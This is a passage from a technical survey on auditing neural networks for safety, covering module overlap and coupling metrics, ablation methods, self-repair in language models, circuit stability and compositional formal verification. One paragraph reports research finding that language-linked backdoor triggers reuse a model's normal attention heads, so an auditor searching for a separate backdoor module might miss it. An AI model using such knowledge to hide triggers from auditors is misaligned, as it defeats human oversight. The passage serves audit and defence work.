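A decomposition can have low overlap and still lose much of the model's accuracy, so Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, test for both. They divide classifiers by class and set three limits. The recombined modules may disagree with the original model on at most 10% of inputs, no two modules may overlap by more than 0.5, and each module must drop at least 30% of the network's units. They measure disagreement on the 20% of inputs about which the original model is least certain, because a small change is most likely to alter the answer there.

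BERT-small, a small language model, passed when sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories, with 5.2% disagreement and a highest overlap of 0.36. It failed when sorting news articles into four categories, where the disagreement was 21%. The image classifiers all failed. Whenever their modules became more distinct, their answers differed more from the original models' answers.

Agreement with the original model is not enough to show that the modules are distinct. On the encyclopaedia task, one version of Wanda, an existing method for removing unneeded weights, gave different answers from the original on only 1% of the uncertain inputs. But its modules overlapped by up to 0.994, and all 14 were nearly the same.

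Even in the successful decomposition, the module for one category disagreed with the original on 51% of the uncertain inputs, which the overall figure did not show. Lee and colleagues do not count this as a failure, because the recombined classifier takes the highest-scoring module's answer and the other modules can compensate. That is reasonable if the modules always run together, but an auditor who wants to check them one at a time needs the figure for the worst module.

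### How much overlap chance produces

An overlap is hard to judge without knowing what random sets would give. If two random sets each contain a fraction $p$ of all parts, their expected Jaccard index is about

$$J_{chance}\approx\frac{p}{2-p}.$$

Two random halves of a network overlap by about 33%, and two random sets of 2% overlap by about 1%.

Language models are useful for testing what low overlap implies. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) studied three models on four groups of academic subjects and four "languages": English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. For each subject or language, they selected the 2% of MLP neurons whose activity was most concentrated on it. The next table compares the overlaps between these sets of neurons, and those from other studies, with the level expected by chance.

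| Sets compared | Share of parts in each set | Measured overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from different domains (Han and colleagues) | 0.1% | 3.0% on average | 0.05% |
| Languages (Armstrong and colleagues) | 2% | At most 0.3% | 1% |
| Academic subjects (Armstrong and colleagues) | 2% | At most 1.6% | 1% |
| MwT's modules (Qi and colleagues) | 15% | 22% on average | 8% |
| CNNSplitter's modules (Qi and colleagues) | 57% | 58% on average | 40% |
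| BERT's modules for encyclopaedia entries (Lee and colleagues) | 50% | At most 36% | 33% |

The 3.0% overlap that Han and colleagues measured between domains is about 60 times the chance level, so tasks in different domains still share many of their most important neurons. MwT's modules have lower coupling than CNNSplitter's, but most of the difference is about what one would expect from their smaller size. BERT's modules are roughly as distinct from one another as random halves of the network.

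In the study by Armstrong and colleagues, the selection rule itself produces low overlap. They ranked neurons by the share of their activity that went to each subject, and a neuron's shares add up to 1, so few neurons can rank near the top for two subjects. Even so, on average, switching off one subject's neurons did at most 2.4 times as much damage to that subject as to the others. The language sets were far more selective, with a ratio of at least 37.

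Even for the language sets, low overlap did not rule out an important dependence. The neurons for code and for English hardly overlapped. The researchers tested both sets on mathematical word problems written in English. Switching off the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching off the same number of random neurons. In two of the three models, switching off the English neurons made little difference. The test used only 150 problems, but the effect of the code neurons appeared in all three models. An auditor who relied on the label "code" and the low overlap would not have expected English word problems to depend on these neurons.

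Measured overlap between tasks also depends on which parts of the model are counted. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the parts of language models that matter for different tasks. For large components, one selection method gave overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between tasks in the Gemma-2 models. For individual neurons, no pair of tasks in any model had an overlap above 0.19, except two closely related sets of science questions. An overlap score therefore means little unless the report states which parts the researchers counted.

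High overlap between components can matter for safety. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compared the attention heads that respond to triggers linked to a language, such as French, with the heads that the model normally uses for that language. The overlaps ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, while a shuffled baseline was near zero. The backdoor apparently reuses some of the model's normal language heads, so an auditor looking for a separate backdoor module might not find one.

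### Do the scores track good design?

Software engineers have had longer to find out whether low coupling and high cohesion accompany good design. Anquetil and Laval (2011), in *Legacy Software Restructuring*, point out that researchers often judged a restructured program by the same scores they had used to restructure it. They instead examined Eclipse, a large programming environment that its developers reorganised in versions 2.1 and 3.0. The new architecture was still in use six years later, so the scores should have improved if they track good design.

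| Eclipse version | Classes | Average cohesion | Average coupling | Packages in the largest dependency cycle group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.1 | 3,209 | 0.099 | 0.058 | 16 |
| 2.1 (restructured) | 4,034 | 0.087 | 0.068 | 21 |
| 3.0 (restructured) | 6,449 | 0.081 | 0.065 | 48 |
| 3.1 | 7,612 | 0.076 | 0.065 | 66 |

Cohesion fell throughout, coupling ended slightly higher, and increasingly large groups of packages depended on one another in cycles. Cohesion fell partly because of how it was calculated. The formula, an early one from Bunch that predates TurboMQ, divides a module's internal connections by the square of its number of classes. A module with three classes and three connections scores $3/9=0.33$, while one with six classes and six connections scores $6/36=0.17$, even though both have the same number of connections per class. The coupling formula has the same flaw, so both scores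 tend to fall as a program grows.

A simpler measure, the number of outside classes that a package uses, avoids this flaw but did no better. In the move to version 3.0, it rose for 75 packages and fell for 25. Anquetil and Laval conclude that the belief in high cohesion and low coupling, as existing metrics measure them, is "largely over-rated". One case isn't conclusive, especially since the developers also added features and the number of classes grew by 60% in the second restructuring. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a better score as proof of a better design.

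Eclipse's plugins, which are larger units than packages, had no circular dependencies. Eclipse requires developers to declare the dependencies between plugins and rejects circular ones. For an auditor, an enforced rule is stronger evidence than a good average because it rules out one kind of connection entirely.

Anquetil and Laval cite earlier studies in which some coupling measures predicted faults well, and one in which a model that included coupling predicted maintenance effort. Like architectural smells, coupling can therefore help an auditor decide which modules to inspect first, but not which to skip.

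Zanetti and Schweitzer offer weaker support. They tracked $Q$ monthly in 28 open-source Java projects, treating packages as modules. $Q$ rose in Jena, a framework for developers, and fell in Azureus, a file-sharing program. In drawings of the dependencies, Jena's packages formed distinct clusters, while those of Azureus became harder to separate. But the drawings and scores come from the same graphs, so their agreement does not show that Jena became easier to maintain. The researchers also acknowledge that dependencies between modules deserve more weight than $Q$ gives them.

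### What to conclude from a good score

A good score on a connection graph means that most of the measured connections lie inside modules. This can make a safety argument more practical, because the auditor has fewer connections between modules to examine. In the example with 201 connections, the auditor has to examine only one to cover every known route between the two groups. The auditor uses the list of connections between modules, and a good score is a sign that this list is short. A low overlap isn't a sign of this, because it doesn't measure how many connections run between the sets.

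A report that relies on coupling or cohesion should therefore include the following:

- **The graph and the settings.** The report should state what counts as a part and as a connection, which kinds of connection the method misses, and how the score changes with any threshold or number of modules that the user chose.
- **A baseline.** For a graph of neurons, this means running the same method on copies of the network with shuffled weights, as Filan and colleagues did. For overlaps, it means random sets of the same size, chosen from the same layers.
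- **Behaviour after the division.** Pan and Rajan's least coupled modules show why accuracy or KL divergence belongs next to every overlap score, for each module as well as for the recombined model.
- **Connections weighted by effect on relevant inputs.** The auditor should measure how much each connection matters on the inputs that the safety claim covers, including rare ones close to the hazard. A weight that is large on paper may have no effect on these inputs, and a small one may decide the output.
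- **The worst links.** For each pair of modules, the report should give the strongest connection and its largest effect on any tested input, along with that input. The true worst case may be larger still.

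## Testing module boundaries by intervention

Coupling and cohesion scores measure how modules connect, not whether a module does the job its label suggests. To find out, an auditor has to change something inside the network and observe the effect. The result depends on how the auditor makes the change and on whether other parts of the network compensate for it.

### What to put in place of a module's output

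Most ablations use one of three replacement values:

- **Zero ablation** replaces the output with zeros. It assumes that zero means "no information", although a part may never output zero in normal use.
- **Mean ablation** uses the average output over a set of inputs. It removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so it assumes that the constant part doesn't matter to the question.
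- **Resample ablation** uses the output from another input. The value is realistic, but it carries information about that other input.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a fourth option, which is to replace the part with the constant that does the least damage on average. This avoids attributing damage to the part's removal when an odd replacement value caused it.

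Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 after a true statement and 2 after a false one. The next part of the network subtracts 4 and outputs "true" if the result is positive and "false" if it is negative.

| Replacement value | After a true statement | After a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | +2, "true" | −2, "false" |
| Zero | −4, "false" | −4, "false" |
| Mean (4) | 0, undecided | 0, undecided |
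| Resampled from a true statement | +2, "true" | +2, "true" |
| Resampled from a false statement | −2, "false" | −2, "false" |

An auditor who tested only false statements would call the neuron unnecessary under zero ablation, because the answer stays the same, but necessary under mean ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe such replacements as doses of the neuron's signal, where 1 is the normal strength, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal. In this example, zero ablation gives a dose of −2 after a true statement and 2 after a false one, so it never removes the signal. In the four language models they studied, the dose varied between pairs of statements, and the experimenter did not control it.

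The verdict can also reverse in the other direction, with a connection looking necessary under zero ablation but irrelevant under resampling. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a small transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections supplies only the position of each character, which does not depend on the text. Zero ablation destroys this information, whereas resampling replaces it with identical information.

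Constants can matter a great deal in an audit. The constant $k$ in the infusion pump's driver is 2 on all ordinary requests. Mean and resample ablation would both replace 2 with 2 and show no effect, yet the pump becomes dangerous when $k$ changes.

### A module with a backup

Suppose part $a$ of a network copies an input $x$, part $b$ supplies whatever $a$ fails to deliver, and part $n$ does nothing:

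$$a=x,\qquad b=\max(0,\,x-a),\qquad n=0,\qquad y=a+b+n.$$

The table shows what happens when $x=1$ and the auditor sets the removed parts to zero.

| Parts removed | $a$ | $b$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $n$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $b$ and $n$ (only $a$ left) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ and $n$ (only $b$ left) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ and $b$ (only $n$ left) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

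Either $a$ or $b$ is enough to produce the output, so removing one part at a time never changes it and makes every part look unnecessary. Removing both $a$ and $b$ does change it. If an output of 1 triggered a dangerous action, removing only $a$ would not prevent it. Removing neurons one at a time similarly understates the importance of the six that handle "an".

In the intact network, $b$ looks exactly like the useless part $n$. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that no score can separate such a pair if it uses only each part's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. The auditor has to remove $a$ first and then test $b$.

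The auditor can find the backup in two other ways. One is to record the activity of other parts as well as the final output. Removing $a$ changes $b$ from 0 to 1, which reveals a connection from $a$ to $b$ that belongs on the list of interfaces. The other is to remove $a$ while holding $b$ at its normal value of 0. The output then falls to 0, which shows how much the intact network relies on $a$.

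Real models show the same combination of high sufficiency and low necessity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes two tests that use a normal prompt and a corrupted one. Noising tests whether a part is necessary by putting its output from the corrupted run into the normal run. Denoising tests whether the part is sufficient by putting its output from the normal run into the corrupted run.

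Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, applied both tests to GPT-2 small on sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the store. They measured the margin, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. Denoising one attention head raised the margin by 2.58, the largest effect of any of the 144 heads. Noising the same head lowered it by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest effect.

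### Compensation in language models

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair or the Hydra effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed during factual recall, another increased its contribution.

The best-documented case is GPT-2 small's prediction of "Mary" in the sentence about the store. Three "name-mover" heads help produce this prediction. When Gong and colleagues removed all three, the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

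Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested whether several families of language models compensate for the loss of an attention head on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They compared a head's direct effect on the correct token's score with the total change after resampling the head. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. The models compensated in this way for many heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Ablation can therefore identify many important heads, but a small effect is weak evidence that a head is unimportant.

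Some of this repair is a side effect of normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, and the rescaling then amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this amplification makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect, although no other component has taken over the head's function. Zero ablation can disturb the scale most, and in one case it raised the correct token's score even though the removed head had been increasing that score.

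Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Of 81 later parts the researchers examined, 52 were counterweights, whose support for the correct verdict grew as the main neurons' signal weakened. This response was nearly linear within the normal range of activations, so ablation exposed a connection that was already active in the intact model rather than switching the counterweights on.

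The coupling tended to be stronger where the weights of the two parts were better aligned, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. If this explanation holds more widely, auditors could find such connections before anything fails. But Ahmad and colleagues tested only one kind of question at one position in the text. Normalisation also explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, so self-repair probably has more than one cause.

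Which heads count as backups in GPT-2 small may depend on the test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced head outputs with those from a corrupted prompt, whereas the original study replaced them with averages. In the corrupted-prompt test, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and one head that had lowered the margin began to raise it.

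Adding the effects of separate ablations also doesn't give the effect of ablating the same parts together. Ablating the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when it is intact but favour the wrong name when it is missing. An auditor therefore cannot use tests of individual modules to predict what happens when several fail together.

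Testing every group of three heads would take 487,344 ablations in this small model. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, needs much less computation. It removes a suspected module and measures how much the effect of ablating each remaining part has grown. It ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. On a wider set of mechanisms, however, its scores correlated only weakly with measured repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

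*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after the first circuit for distinguishing living from non-living things was removed, a second search found almost nothing in four models. This is useful evidence against a compact backup circuit, but it does not rule out a backup that is spread over many connections or appears only on other data.

### How circuit scores depend on the method

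Researchers often summarise a sufficiency test as faithfulness, the percentage of the model's margin that remains when they ablate everything outside a circuit. The original study of the name-mover circuit reported 87%. Miller and colleagues found that other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The methods differed in whether they ablated whole heads or single connections, whether they replaced activations with means or resampled values, and whether they ablated at every token position.

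The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing the circuit's margin by the intact model's. Suppose the intact model has margins of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has margins of 3 and 2. Dividing the average margins gives 100%, while averaging the two percentages gives 137.5%. The 100% score is misleading because the circuit doesn't match the model's margin on either prompt.

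Miller and colleagues found that scores vary widely between prompts and recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that this variation is largely harmless because extreme scores often result from how the measure is defined. For example, a small error can become a huge percentage when the intact model's margin is tiny. An auditor can avoid that problem by reporting the absolute change on the worst prompt, which still shows whether the circuit fails there.

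The auditor should choose the ablation method before seeing results and repeat the test with at least one other method. A stricter test in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers the full continuous range of replacement values that inputs close to a given input could produce. A circuit passes only if no value in that range changes the output by more than a set amount.

### Tests with a known answer

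Before relying on a recovery method, an auditor can try it on a network whose structure is known. Tracr, the tool behind the character-counting example, compiles a written program directly into a transformer's weights. Miller and colleagues used two Tracr networks to test three algorithms that search for circuits by resampling or an approximation of it. All three algorithms were perfect when the reference was the circuit required under resampling, but made mistakes when it was the circuit required under zero ablation. A low benchmark score may therefore mean only that the method and the reference use different ablations.

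The parts of compiled networks also interact unusually little. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked the 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and found that in 99 of them the effect of changing one part never depended on the state of the others. A method can do well on such networks without being able to handle backups. The count excludes networks trained, rather than compiled, to follow a known algorithm.

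Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, instead trained ordinary networks on tasks with known sub-functions. In one task, two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and two other outputs only on the remaining inputs. Nine networks learned it perfectly. For each input-output pair, the researchers multiplied the sizes of the weights along every connecting path and summed the products. Only the three networks with a single hidden layer had clearly smaller sums for pairs where the output did not depend on the input. In the six deeper networks, the weights did not reveal the two halves of the task.

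This measure ignores whether weights are positive or negative, so it counts two strong paths that cancel each other out as two strong connections. The deeper networks may keep the two halves separate in their behaviour even if the measure finds strong connections between them. An auditor could check by changing the first two inputs and seeing whether the last two outputs change. But separation that relies on cancellation is fragile, because a fault in one path would let the other affect the outputs.

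Patil and colleagues remove neurons and then connections, retraining after each round, for as long as accuracy holds. In networks that read two handwritten digits side by side, this produced two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. On a harder task that combined the digits, the method usually failed to separate the middle layers. Pruning and retraining also create a new network, so its modules are not evidence about the original one.

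### Learned masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, test for known sub-functions without retraining the weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the network on the whole task and freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9.
3. Train these probabilities on one sub-task, with a penalty for keeping weights, and turn them into a mask that keeps or deletes each weight.
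4. Test the masked network on every sub-task. Then invert the mask, so that only the deleted weights remain, and test again.

The first test in step 4 checks sufficiency, and the inverted mask checks necessity. In one experiment, networks had to add two separate pairs of numbers. The table gives their accuracy after the researchers trained a mask on the first pair.

| Network and weights kept | First sum | Second sum |
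|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network, mask | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward network, inverted mask | 20% | 94% |
| Recurrent network, mask | 100% | 1% |
| Recurrent network, inverted mask | 2% | 100% |

The networks had learned addition twice, using largely separate weights, so an auditor who verified one adder would still have to verify the other.

In another experiment, networks added or multiplied numbers using the same inputs and outputs. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. Comparing the two experiments, Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where data enters and leaves the network than on how similar the tasks are. Networks that translated commands such as "jump twice" into actions also needed special weights for some combinations of words, even though the same rules applied to all of them. A module labelled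 "follows the rule for *twice*" might therefore work for only some verbs.

Training a mask is a search for weights that can do the sub-task, so it may find a route the intact network does not normally use. The inverted mask helps detect this, but it gives a clear result only when the sub-tasks use separate weights, because removing shared weights damages both sub-tasks.

### Whether the same modules come back

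An auditor can't write a lasting specification for a module whose members change each time the method runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes the instability of circuit discovery to three factors. A part's importance varies between inputs, researchers average it over a limited sample, and a cut-off then turns small differences into inclusion or exclusion. With a cut-off of 0.100, for instance, a part that scores 0.101 on one sample and 0.099 on the next is included in the first circuit but excluded from the second. The paper allows that a circuit may have a stable core even if its other members change.

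A better estimator can reduce the variation between samples, but rewording the prompts causes a deeper problem. According to *Demystifying Variance*, prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits, so an auditor who recovers a module from one wording may miss the parts that handle the same request in another. As with repeated runs of Bunch, the auditor can repeat the recovery on new samples and wordings and treat as settled only the parts that appear every time. Methods that start from random values also need to be run with several seeds, as the weak match between repeated VPD runs showed.

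Agreement between runs still doesn't make an explanation unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit. The researchers found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and an average of 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

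They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. For example, XOR can be computed as "either input but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both candidates fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. These explanations are incompatible because they assign different computations to the same neurons or put the same step in different places.

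As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, so networks that perform more tasks may allow fewer interpretations. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large language model to check this. Méloux and colleagues removed everything outside a circuit at once, so some of the 85 circuits might fail the partial removals that VPD uses.

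Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations may be acceptable if they predict and control the behaviour equally well. The differences between them matter for a safety argument if they predict different behaviour on an untested input or after a fault. An auditor can look for an intervention for which two rival decompositions predict different results, and run it. If neither is ruled out, the safety claim should hold under both.

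### An order for the tests

The sequence below starts with tests that could make the later ones pointless. The third column refers to the conditions for a component-wise argument.

| Test | What failure looks like | What a pass supports | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the method on networks with a known answer | It misses known parts or adds others | Confidence in the method | Any condition for the audited model |
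| 2. Repeat the recovery with new samples, wordings and seeds | Parts move between modules | Checkable specifications, by fixing what they describe | That the specifications are true |
| 3. Ablate the module in at least two ways | Nothing changes, or the methods disagree | Coverage, by showing that the module matters | That nothing else matters |
| 4. Remove the module and retest the other parts | Another part's effect grows | Coverage, by finding missing backups | That no widely spread backup exists |
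| 5. Keep the module and remove other parts, in full, in part and adversarially | The output changes | Coverage, by showing that the residue is small on tested inputs | A worst-case bound on the residue |
| 6. Change the module while holding its declared connections fixed | Another module's activity changes | Complete interfaces | Freedom from interference |

To apply the sixth test to the pump, the auditor holds the dose $d$ at 10 and gives the limiter different requests. The flow should stay at 20, because $d$ is the limiter's only declared connection to the driver. It stays at 20 when the request is 50, but rises to 50 when the request is 95, because the limiter has overwritten $k$.

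All six tests only sample inputs, so none can establish validity beyond the test set. Failures are more informative because they show what to repair. If the fourth or sixth test fails, the auditor can add the missing part or connection to the decomposition, or merge the two modules, then repeat the tests from the third onwards. If ablation methods disagree in the third test, the auditor should check whether the module supplies a constant that other modules depend on and, if so, include it in the module's contract.

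## Verifying modules one at a time and combining the results

An ablation test checks only a sample of inputs, whereas a formal proof covers every input in a stated range. Researchers have proved safety claims about systems, such as cars and medical devices, that contain a neural network. In these proofs, the whole network is one component with boundaries that engineers chose. An auditor of recovered modules needs proofs about parts of a network, and nobody designed the boundaries of those parts. Such proofs exist, but mostly for very small models.

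### Systems in which the network is one component

Let $N$ be a network and $\Phi(N)$ a safety claim about the system that contains it. Engineers can split the proof by finding a specification $\psi$ for which they can show

$$\psi(N)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \psi(f)\Rightarrow\Phi(f)\ \text{ for every function } f.$$

The left part concerns only the network, and an automatic solver can check it. The right part concerns physics and ordinary software, and assumes only that the network is a function that meets its contract. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes Vehicle, a language for writing $\psi$ once and using it in both parts. Vehicle translates the specification for a network solver and for four theorem provers, which are programs that check human-written proofs.

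In one example, a controller steers a car in a crosswind. It reads the current sensor value $x_0$ and the previous one $x_1$. Its contract requires that if both values are between −3.25 and 3.25, its output $v$ must satisfy $|v+2x_0-x_1|<1.25$. If the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25, any controller that meets this contract keeps the car on the road forever.

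A harder example is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. The network takes five facts about the patient as input, has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and outputs a dose. Its contract limits the sum of the current concentration in the blood and the peak that the new dose will add. The proof assumes that each dose peaks before the next one is given, so the concentration from earlier doses can only fall. It takes about 1,200 lines and shows that the total concentration never exceeds the safe limit, however many doses the patient receives. If developers replace the network, they only have to recheck $\psi$.

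Daggitt and colleagues trained this network to satisfy the contract, mainly to show that a network could. They modelled the body as a single volume of blood. The theorem prover also accepts the solver's result for the network without checking it, so an error in the solver would undermine the whole proof.

Proving a contract for every component is often impossible. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines proofs with simulated tests and stated assumptions. The paper's emergency-braking system takes the median of distance estimates from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar and laser manufacturers guarantee accuracy under certain conditions. When both are accurate, so is the median, whatever the camera reports. The guaranteed conditions hold in 35% of the simulated scenes, so all the testing time can go to the other 65%.

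After eight hours of tests, the combined analysis showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55% at the same confidence. In a similar study of a drone, the bounds were 99.81% for the combined analysis and 99.61% for whole-system testing.

The braking study used a simulated camera that added random noise to the true distance, not a real vision network, and its bounds apply only to the simulator. Still, the study shows how much a known boundary helps, because the radar is a separate device with its own guarantee. Daggitt and colleagues think the inside of a network has "no semantically meaningful decomposition". Interpretability researchers hope to find one, and several have tried to prove properties of the parts.

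### Contracts at an inner layer

The easiest place to cut a network is between two layers. In a simple feedforward network, everything after the cut depends only on the activations at the cut, so listing those activations captures every connection between the two parts. In a transformer, everything after the cut depends only on the residual stream at all token positions, within a single forward pass.

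Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, write contracts about which neurons in a layer are on (above zero) or off. To prove that inputs satisfying $A$ give outputs satisfying $B$, they look for an on-off pattern $\sigma$ in one layer, then prove $A\Rightarrow\sigma$ for the network up to and including that layer and $\sigma\Rightarrow B$ for the layers after it.

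Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons, $u$ and $w$, and the network scores two classes as $u-w$ and $w-u$. If $u$ is on and $w$ is off, the first class always scores higher. The auditor then only has to show that the earlier layers turn $u$ on and $w$ off for every input in question.

The researchers applied this to a network that advises drones how to avoid collisions and has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. They learned likely patterns from 384,221 inputs and used one at the fifth layer to prove that the network reports no conflict for a certain range of distances, angles and speeds. The split proof took 7 minutes, compared with 31 minutes for proving this for the whole network at once.

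Two other properties were harder to verify because no single pattern covered all the relevant inputs. The researchers divided the inputs into many regions and checked them in parallel. One proof had not finished after 12 hours without this division. With it, some regions took about an hour and the rest took at most 2 hours 10 minutes each. Because the regions ran in parallel, the total computation may not have fallen as much as the waiting time.

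The 7-minute proof required constraining 48 neurons in the fifth layer. The contract therefore describes the layer's on-off state almost completely, and the two halves of the network are stages of one computation rather than modules with separate jobs. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a later tool that can also use the neurons' actual values. The paper lists run-time monitoring among the tool's uses, so an auditor could watch for inputs on which a pattern does not hold.

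A contract can also give a range for each activation at the cut. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) describes a method that calculates such ranges for the early layers and then verifies only the later ones. The ranges are safe to rely on but don't capture relations between neurons. If two neurons both equal an input $x$ between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but their separate ranges allow anything from −1 to 1. A true safety claim can therefore fail the check.

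### Proofs shortened by an explanation

Researchers who know how a model works can use that knowledge to avoid checking every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. The explanation of how these models work is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to.

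The model's output is the sum of what the head copies, weighted by its attention, and a direct path that bypasses the head. A proof can treat the attention, the copying and the direct path separately, then assume the worst possible value for whatever the explanation leaves out. Such a proof is a small-scale version of a component-wise audit. The table gives average results for 151 trained models.

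| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the three parts but check each exhaustively | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation of the parts as well | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without a correction for shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |

The correction in the last two rows addresses the problem that arose with the two neurons that both equal $x$. When two parts depend on the same token, worst cases found separately may require that token to take different values. Gross and colleagues move the average effect of the shared token from one part to the other before finding the worst cases, which doubles the proven accuracy.

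Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds, but among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter when the explanation matched the model more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation of a model. An auditor with two rival decompositions of a small model could compare the bounds that each one supports.

The proofs concern average accuracy over all inputs. A proven accuracy of 95.3% does not show which inputs make up the other 4.7%, and a safety claim may depend on those inputs. The models are also much simpler than a language model, with no MLPs or normalisation.

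### Circuits with guarantees

If a network is small, a solver can check whether everything outside a circuit is irrelevant for a given set of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, the researchers connect a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. They use a solver to determine whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance for any image close to a given one. Starting from the whole network, they remove one part at a time and keep each removal only if the solver verifies that the outputs stay within the tolerance.

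The table compares these certified circuits with ones found by the same procedure using sampled inputs instead of a solver. The third column shows how often the circuits found by sampling passed the solver's test, which the certified circuits always pass.

| Images | Average parts, sampled / certified | Sampled circuits that pass | Average time, sampled / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 s / 50 min |
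| Digits (MNIST) | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 s / 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 s / 17 min |
| Taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s / 3 min |

Most of the sampled circuits fail, although they are only a few parts smaller. This is strong evidence against treating a sampled sufficiency test as a guarantee. The certificate covers only small changes to particular images. It shows that the circuit agrees with the network, but not that either behaves safely.

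One theorem in the paper shows that adding parts to a circuit never invalidates its certificate, provided the certificate covers a whole range of inputs and lets the parts outside the circuit take any values in a wide enough range. An auditor could therefore merge two circuits certified for different inputs and keep both guarantees, which VPD only encourages through training. But the range of values has to include combinations of activations that may never occur in the real network, which makes the proof harder.

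Guarantees for larger models exist, but of a weaker kind. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, worked with models up to GPT-2 small and certified that a circuit's members stay the same when someone edits the examples used to find it. They run a discovery method on many random subsets of the examples and keep a part if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs. If each run drops an example with probability $p$, the decision survives any $r$ additions, removals or replacements, where

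$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p}\right\rfloor.$$

With $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.9$, $r$ is 5. On language tasks, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. Stable membership does not show what the circuit does. The method also omits parts whose membership it cannot determine, and the auditor should count these as residue instead of assuming they are harmless.

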